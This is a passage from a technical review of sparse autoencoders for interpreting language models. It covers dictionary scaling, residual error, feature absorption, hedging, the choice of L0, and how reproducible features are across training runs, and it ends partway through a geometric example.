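The interpretability ratings were good but covered few features. Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and judged the explanations, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Opus also rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that fits the feature's description cleanly. Strong activations fitted the descriptions well, while weaker ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other bridges and monuments. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't show what share of the 12 million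 features have a single meaning.

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. The group chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the training data. They then checked whether any of the five features most active on a name was specifically about that concept. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use to have an even chance.

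A model can evidently know a concept well without the sparse autoencoder (SAE) learning a feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They couldn't tell whether getting a feature depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data or in the model's, because the two datasets were very similar.

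### An example with Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result is connected with Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r. If a network stored 100 million concepts, and the concept with rank r occurred on one token in r, an average token would contain about 19 concepts (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000,000). The 100 million figure is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many concepts a large model stores.

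At best, a dictionary of one million features covers the million most common concepts. These make up 1% of the concepts but 76% of occurrences, so an average of 4.6 concepts per token have no feature. The 12 million working features of the largest Anthropic dictionary would cover 12% of the concepts and 89% of occurrences, leaving about 2 concepts per token without a feature.

In a training run of 40 billion tokens, the millionth most common concept occurs about 40,000 times and the rarest about 400 times. Even the rarest concept is in the data, but a dictionary of one million features is too small to include it.

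Shortage of data becomes a problem when researchers store a limited set of activations and train on it repeatedly, which they often do to avoid recomputing activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that a concept with frequency p is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. For the rarest concept in the example and 100 million stored activations, this probability is 37%, and repeated training on the same activations cannot supply a missing concept. The real risk is probably higher, because a rare concept tends to occur several times in one document and not at all in many others.

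Koriagin and colleagues measured how many different activations an SAE needs before more of them stop noticeably improving its reconstruction. On a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 1.28 billion training examples in total, a dictionary of about 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million different activations, and one of about 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million. The requirement grew in proportion to dictionary size, and at the same rate a million features would need 1.3 to 2.6 billion. These figures probably understate what rare features need, since those features contribute little to the average reconstruction.

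How much the missing concepts matter depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If the frequency of the concept at rank r were proportional to 1/r^1.5, as in one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a million features would still cover only 1% of the concepts, but those concepts would account for more than 99.9% of all occurrences. The dictionary would then look almost complete on ordinary text, although a researcher looking for a particular rare concept would be no more likely to find it.

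### OpenAI's scaling law

In June 2024, a month after the Anthropic paper, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gave a formula for how the reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. The group trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 until they stopped improving. With n features in the dictionary and k active on each token, the error is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

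with α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The first term falls as the dictionary grows, and falls faster when more features are active. The second doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that no increase in dictionary size can lower. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Features (n) | Error with k = 32 | Error with k = 128 |
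|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the group's largest dictionary, which had 16 million features. The formula also holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

With k = 32, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many features. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for full training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so total compute would have to rise more than 1,000-fold. The group warned that this growth rate can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no training examples.

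Dead features turned out to result largely from training methods. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's tests died. OpenAI initialized the encoder rows to equal the base vectors and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead after 40 billion tokens. The 65% of features that were dead in Anthropic's largest dictionary therefore reflect early training methods more than a limit on what a given compute budget can achieve.

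Later studies have mostly tested smaller dictionaries more thoroughly. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simplified version of OpenAI's formula, without the floor, to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features. These SAEs covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models, whereas OpenAI had fitted the formula at only one layer of GPT-4. At a similar depth, error fell with dictionary size at nearly the same rate in Gemma 2 as in GPT-4, but the rate varied considerably between Gemma 2's layers. Enough compute for one layer may therefore be too little for another.

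### The error that remains

When the OpenAI group replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature reconstruction, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated the part of the activations that such reconstructions leave unexplained, which they call "dark matter".

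For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the best linear fit from the original activation predicted part of the error vector. This part is called linear error, and the remainder is called nonlinear error. Linear error made up between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0 as the number of features grew more than tenfold. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

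If the nonlinear part of an SAE's error doesn't shrink when the dictionary gains features, it probably doesn't consist of concepts that a larger dictionary would capture. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less accurately than the other, and its features were harder to interpret. Adding either part of the error to the model's activations worsened the model's predictions in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part still matters. Replacing the single-step encoder with a slower search for better feature activations reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

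Zaher and colleagues propose that the floor is partly due to curvature. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate it. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, and the error left by the largest dictionary depended mainly on how curved the surface was. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, only six layers had enough SAEs of different sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, layers with more curvature had higher floors. This suggests that curvature contributes to the floor, but the layers also differed in other ways. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would persist in an unlimited dictionary.

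Curved structures could also take up features that would otherwise represent rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that additional features kept reducing the loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which only the most common concept kept benefiting from extra features in this way. The dictionary represented just 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features went to the one curved structure. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features stopped reducing the loss early on. The group couldn't say which case is closer to real networks.

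The error floor also depends on L0, the average number of features active on each token. Koriagin and colleagues estimated that explained variance for their Llama SAEs with 32 active features would level off at 0.760 even with unlimited features and data. A JumpReLU SAE with about 32,000 features reached 0.763, but it had about 100 features active on each token. A lower error therefore doesn't necessarily mean a dictionary contains more concepts.

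### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set, which they call atoms, and prove a theorem about dictionaries that are too small to hold all of them. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all atoms ranked below the m most common. A dictionary of m features with a sufficiently low loss and a suitable L0 contains a close match for every atom with

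pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

In their analogy, someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might coin a single word for both. Describing a tree on its own would then require a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better. The theorem therefore requires that no two atoms always occur together.

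The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In the Zipf example, the concepts beyond the first million have a total share of 4.6. No single concept can have a share above 1, so with C at 1 or more the theorem doesn't guarantee the recovery of any concept. Under the steeper law, it guarantees a number proportional to the cube root of m, which is 100 for a million features. Dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered far more than the guaranteed number, so the case rests mainly on experiments. The theory makes three predictions:

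- Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share many features.
- Large enough dictionaries have features for both broad concepts and the narrower concepts within them.

The group tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from 90 million texts, and matched base vectors with the usual threshold of 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the base vectors for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the group compared activations instead, 60% and 66% had a match.

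Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their base vectors. For principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The broad patterns in the texts therefore differed too much for similar data alone to easily explain the dictionaries' overlap.

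To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for features that matched known hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species. On average, the matches were best at the two largest dictionary sizes, for both broad and narrow categories. The feature for words beginning with "a" got worse at intermediate sizes and then recovered. This dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest ones, so the cause was probably too low an L0 rather than too few features.

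These results are good evidence that enlarging a small dictionary doesn't simply replace its features with unrelated ones, but they are weaker evidence about language models. An embedding model's vector summarises a finished text, while a language model's activation also carries information for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues leave such activations to future work. The 70% figure also comes from fairly small dictionaries, which contain mostly common features. The rare features in a dictionary with millions of features may be much less consistent. A feature can also persist at every dictionary size without having a single meaning, because the matching rule compares only vectors or activations.

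### How much could compute alone close?

More compute could probably supply features for many of the missing concepts, but the amount needed rises steeply as concepts get rarer. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. If the number of tokens grew only as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, as OpenAI measured, the factor would be about 1,500. Both figures cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. More efficient methods could reduce the compute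 needed, as they did for dead features.

Larger dictionaries should also separate some of the concepts that now share a feature, as happened with "transform". But this depends on choosing a suitable L0, which extra compute alone doesn't ensure. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries tend to miss more of the text they should respond to.

More compute alone seems unlikely to reduce the nonlinear error. The error barely changed when Engels and colleagues used larger dictionaries, and if curvature is the cause, reducing the error would require a different kind of dictionary or a higher L0.

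## How does the sparsity objective mix meanings?

More compute doesn't change the loss, and several kinds of bad feature lower it.

### What the loss rewards

A TopK SAE with k = 1 could have a dictionary with one feature for each distinct direction among the training activations, and use those directions as its encoder rows. The feature pointing in the same direction as an activation would always have the largest value, so that feature alone would reconstruct the activation perfectly. No dictionary could be more accurate or sparser. But each feature would stand for one token in one passage, and the dictionary would be no easier to understand than the activations themselves.

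Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but their loss is also a poor guide to meaning. *SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own fixed direction. It scores each feature as a detector of the concept it matches best, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the feature's activations are correct) with recall (how many of the concept's occurrences it catches). The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, which probably explains part of the gap. However, the design with the most accurate reconstructions was poor at recovering the concepts.

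### Splitting

Splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, who first described splitting, found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, they found three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

The sparsity penalty encourages features that combine meanings, because fewer features then need to be active at once. Suppose a network represents a word's first letter and whether that letter is a capital. A dictionary could cover both properties with 28 features, one for each letter and one for each case, but two would be active on every word. With 52 features, such as "starts with capital L" and "starts with small l", only one would be active. The penalty therefore favors the 52 combined features if the dictionary has room for them.

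Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this pair of features for L in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). To measure splitting, they trained a probe to recognise a first letter from only the k most useful features, then added one more feature and counted a split if F1 rose by more than 0.03. The second feature helped considerably for L but hardly at all for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. The researchers don't consider splitting necessarily harmful, since both halves are easy to identify.

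Splitting may also be temporary, as it was for the feature for words beginning with "a" in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries.

### Absorption

Absorption is less visible. A general feature stops activating on certain examples, and a more specific feature supplies its part of the reconstruction there.

Let **a** be the direction for "starts with L" and **b** the direction for "lion", perpendicular and each of length one. Ignoring everything else, the activation is **a** + **b** on the word "lion" and **a** on other words beginning with L. These two dictionaries both rebuild "lion" exactly:

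| On the word "lion" | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Base vector of the L feature | **a** | **a** |
| Base vector of the "lion" feature | **b** | (**a** + **b**)/√2 |
| Strengths of the two features | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The encoder can achieve this by using **a** − **b** as the row for the L feature, which gives 1 on other L words and 0 on "lion". The reconstruction error is zero in both columns, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and so the loss. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another concept, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

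Chanin and colleagues prove the same for partial absorption, in which the "lion" feature carries only a share δ of **a**. The average sum of strengths is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both concepts and p₁₀ the share that start with L but aren't "lion". The sum falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the error stays at zero. Their proof lets the base vector grow longer. With its length fixed at one, 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to the 1.41 in the table.

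The argument requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. In simulations with four concepts and four features, the SAE recovered all the concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two features. If the general concept also varied in strength, its feature stayed weakly active alongside the specific concept's feature and switched off only when the general concept was weak.

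The main example from a real model is a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" activates instead. The "short" feature's base vector points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction, but the feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's base vector.

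The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that a probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if all the main features for its first letter are inactive and one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, has a much larger effect on the answer than any other. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The rate probably understates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. However, first letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, so the test doesn't show how common absorption is for looser concepts such as deception.

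With a high enough penalty, the specific features can disappear instead. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when one feature for a family such as fruit becomes cheaper than separate features for its members. With k members active and α the size of what distinguishes each from the family direction, the threshold is

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With k active members, separate features add kλ to the loss, while a single feature adds λ plus an error of kα². The two are equal when λ = kα²/(k − 1). With two active members and α = 0.5, the single feature gives the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.5. The paper calls this absorption too, although here the general feature remains and the specific ones are lost.

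### Hedging

Reconstruction error can also mix concepts. If a dictionary has no room for a concept, a feature for a correlated concept can reduce the error by including part of the missing one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with a single-feature SAE and activations made from two perpendicular concepts, A and B:

- When A and B occurred independently, the feature matched A.
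- When B occurred only together with A, the feature included some of B, about a quarter as much as of A.
- When B was less common in the presence of A, the feature included a negative amount of B.

A strong sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing when B was merely more common alongside A. It didn't help in the second and third cases, where including B didn't make the feature activate more often.

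In one of their examples, concept A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with concept B on 10%, always at strength 1. A feature for A alone misses B on a tenth of the inputs, so its average squared error is 0.1. If the encoder row must equal the base vector, the best vector is about 0.96A + 0.29B, with an average error of 0.07. This feature is slightly wrong when A occurs alone, but that added error is smaller than the reduction in error when both concepts occur.

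To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new features. If an old feature had been carrying part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's base vector should lose that part. They measured how much the old features' base vectors differed between the two SAEs in the directions of the new features' base vectors, and subtracted the difference expected for random directions.

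In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction responds to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links.

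Dictionaries for language models almost certainly have fewer features than the models have concepts, so some hedging is likely in every dictionary. Making the dictionary larger reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. In the simulations, an SAE with one feature per concept separated correlated concepts correctly, so this form of hedging might disappear with unlimited compute. Absorption would remain, because it lowers the loss even when every concept has a feature.

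### An L0 that is too low

A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from five concepts, with two present on average and one positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each came to include part of the first concept. When the correlations were negative, those features included a negative amount of it instead. They suggest that a feature for French poetry might likewise contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

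A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present in each input. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them all. At an L0 of 18, some features mixed concepts but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every feature mixed concepts. The researchers also limited the correct dictionary to five active features per input. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. Researchers usually prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0, so they would choose the incorrect SAE over the correct dictionary.

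The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate a suitable one:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in L0.
2. For each SAE, compute how far every activation in a batch extends along every base vector.
3. Sort all these values from highest to lowest and read off the one at position n times the batch size, where n is about half the number of features.
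4. Choose the L0 at which this value is lowest or, if the curve is flat there, the point just before it rises sharply towards low L0.

Most concepts are absent from any particular activation, so a base vector that stands for one concept should have a value near zero on most activations. A vector that mixes several concepts will more often have a large value. In the simulation with 50 concepts, the minimum was at the correct L0 of 11.

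For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200. On a set of more than 100 classification tasks, probes limited to a few features also performed best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

But a target L0 of 200 doesn't suit every purpose. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, Gemma Scope features were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Features had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and low precision and high recall at a high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that some features had become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others had become more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every feature.

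The encoder also restricts which concepts a feature can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that a feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't match a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest. TopK can handle some of these concepts, but it activates the same number of features on every token, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in two dimensions. In the paper's experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their design. Changing the penalty alone wouldn't give such concepts a single good feature.

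### Is there a smallest unit?

A complete list of a model's features would ideally consist of units that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger dictionaries approach such a list.

They first took two dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, and added features from the larger to the smaller one at a time. The 657 features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the small dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, because they added information it had missed. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". More similar features tended to increase the error by representing the same information twice. Some of these resembled several features of the small dictionary at once, suggesting that they were combinations of those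 features.

The sparsity penalty can encourage an autoencoder to combine independent concepts into a single feature, a failure called composition. If images contain shapes in three colours and three forms, six features can describe them, with one colour feature and one form feature active for each shape. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active for each shape. Unlike absorption, composition doesn't require a hierarchy between the concepts, but it uses more features.

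Those extra features may take the place of features for rare concepts. In Michaud and colleagues' simple model, giving a feature to a concept with frequency p reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ). By the arithmetic of the "lion" example, adding a feature for two concepts that occur together with frequency q reduces it by about 0.59λq. With λ = 0.1, the feature for the combination reduces the loss more than the feature for the rare concept if the combination is over 15 times as common.

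To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 base vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each base vector from an average of 4 out of 2,304 new vectors. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split the feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

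As a test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The wrong options were random features, which made the test fairly easy. The descriptions were also based partly on the feature being tested, but this probably helped little because each part belonged to about 85 features on average.

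The new vectors closely resembled the base vectors of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. Replacing each new vector with the nearest base vector and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many features of a large dictionary are thus approximately sums of features from a smaller one. But the smaller dictionary lacks concepts that the larger one has. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic units, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

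This is good evidence that making a dictionary larger doesn't by itself produce units that can't be divided further, but it doesn't rule out that such units exist. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the base vectors, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes a feature. It was also trained for sparsity, so its own vectors may be combinations. Absorption would also explain the "capital E" component in the Einstein feature. If that is the cause, the network may have a separate direction for the first letter that the SAE has merged with the name.

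Peng and colleagues argue that smallest units exist under certain assumptions. They prove that if every activation is an exact sum of at most K vectors from a fixed set, and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then any other exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K active features, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least 2K.

A hierarchy violates the theorem's condition about combinations, because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". The theorem also concerns the largest number of features active on any input, while the sparsity penalty lowers the average number, so the theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary full of combinations. The two groups' experiments are compatible, because a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's features, as Peng and colleagues found, and add many combinations of them.

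### Polysemantic features and unreliable detectors

Hedging and a low L0 make features polysemantic by mixing several concepts into both the encoder row and the base vector. As a result, a feature responds to the wrong inputs and adds the wrong content to the reconstruction. The extra components are often small, so the mixing may show only in a feature's weak activations and its effects on the model's output. Positively correlated concepts are often related in meaning, so a person may think a feature that mixes them is just a little vague.

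Splitting and composition usually leave features coherent but narrow. A feature for "blue square", for example, has a clear meaning, but someone who wants to detect blue has to find the features for all blue shapes. Finding only one would mislead them about when the model represents the colour.

After absorption, the general feature is still coherent, and nearly all its activations fit its description, but it misses some cases it should cover. The specific feature is active only on "lion", but its base vector also carries "starts with L", so switching it off removes both. A feature can therefore carry two meanings in its output even when its activations suggest only one.

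Absorption may explain the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger dictionaries, although other causes could produce the same decline.

Training methods such as *C²R* (2026) and *Tree SAE* (2026) are designed to reduce these problems. Both papers measure composition by how similar each base vector is to its nearest neighbour, but this measure can also detect splitting.

Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature to detect a problem. A deception feature could activate on most examples of deception but not on one kind, because that kind is common enough to have its own feature.

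## Do the same features return when training is repeated?

Absorption and hedging lower the loss, so they should appear in every training run, but other faults vary between runs. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can be about equally accurate and still have partly different dictionaries, so a researcher who finds a useful feature in one may find nothing like it in the other.

### Matching features between SAEs

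The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers first have to work out which feature in one SAE corresponds to which in another. They usually count two features as a match if their base vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means the vectors are at most about 46 degrees apart. In GPT-2 small, this threshold is far above what chance would usually produce, because activation vectors have 768 dimensions and two random directions in such a space rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

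A feature's partner can be the most similar feature in the other SAE, or an algorithm can pair all the features one to one to maximize total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods match almost exactly the same features.

With more than two SAEs, the share that contain a match estimates how likely a feature is to return. For one SAE with base vectors dᵢ and N others, Gerasimov and colleagues' estimate of this reappearance probability is

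p̂ᵢ = (1/N) × (number of other SAEs k in which maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7)

where dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the base vector of feature j in SAE k. With 95 other SAEs, a feature that has a match in 71 of them scores 0.75. The paper's 5% limit for unstable features then means matches in at most 4 SAEs. The group calls a feature stable if it has matches in at least 95% of the SAEs, which here means 91.

### How many features return

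Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They paired features one to one by their base vectors and again by their encoder rows. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two TopK SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

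Most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some features might therefore never return, however many times someone repeats the training.

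Features without a counterpart had lower explanation scores on average, but many were easy to describe, such as the one mentioned earlier for country names in court citations. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token. Features had an average probability of about 0.75 of reappearing. Many returned in nearly every SAE, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for this setting, with 8% or 10% of features unstable and 45% or 52% stable.

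As the group increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also depends on the layer. It was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% in layer 10, and between 0.5% and 4% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, quadrupling the dictionary size raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

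### Why ReLU SAEs agree more

Both groups found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of GPT-2 include these:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
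| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

At a similar L0, the ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, so there appears to be a tradeoff between stability and accuracy. But lower accuracy can't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 is nearly as accurate as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and has about a ninth as many unstable features.

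Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local minima, so training can settle in different ones. TopK may make this worse because a tiny change in an activation can change which features it keeps. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that additional constraints leave fewer almost equally good solutions.

An identity that Peng and colleagues use shows how a penalty can settle a choice that TopK leaves open. Take the earlier example, in which **a** is the direction for "starts with L" and **b** the direction for "lion", which never occurs without **a**. For any λ of zero or more,

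**a** + **b** = (1 + λ)**a** + (**b** − λ**a**)

An SAE can therefore use **b** − λ**a**, scaled to length one, as the base vector of its "lion" feature and make the L feature stronger to compensate. Both features are active on the same words as before, so TopK does not favor any value of λ. But once λ exceeds about 1.02, the new base vector has a cosine below 0.7 with **b**, and the matching rule counts the "lion" feature as missing.

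An L1 penalty favors smaller values of λ, because larger values require larger strengths. The solution with the lowest penalty is absorption, in which the L feature is inactive on "lion". Runs with an L1 penalty could therefore produce matching features because they all share this error.

### What the unstable features do

Unstable features in GPT-2 are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To compare their effects fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Based on the average frequencies, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Switching off the unstable features still reduced explained variance only slightly, while switching off the stable ones reduced it considerably. The model's predictions also changed less when the unstable features were switched off, so an unstable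 feature probably matters less even on the tokens where it is active.

Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the group compared the descriptions that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable features' descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones'. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

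Checking whether features return also reveals a problem that explanation scores miss. Heap and colleagues found that features of networks with random weights can be easy to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same high explanation scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but few of its features returned when they repeated the SAE training.

Individual unstable features don't return, but their base vectors tend to point into the same part of the activation space in every run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their base vectors in one SAE worked almost as well on another SAE, with an F1 of around 0.7.

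Unstable features also use fewer dimensions than stable ones. Effective rank counts the dimensions that a set of vectors occupies, giving less weight to those it barely uses. For equally large samples, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and 620 for stable ones, out of 768. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features closely approximated those of another SAE's unstable features. But two random 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap considerably anyway, so the classifier is more convincing evidence.

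### One plane, several dictionaries

A plane is enough to show how a subspace can return without its features. Suppose one SAE has three base vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Another SAE has the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees:

e₁ = (0.5, 0.87), e₂ = (−1, 0), e₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

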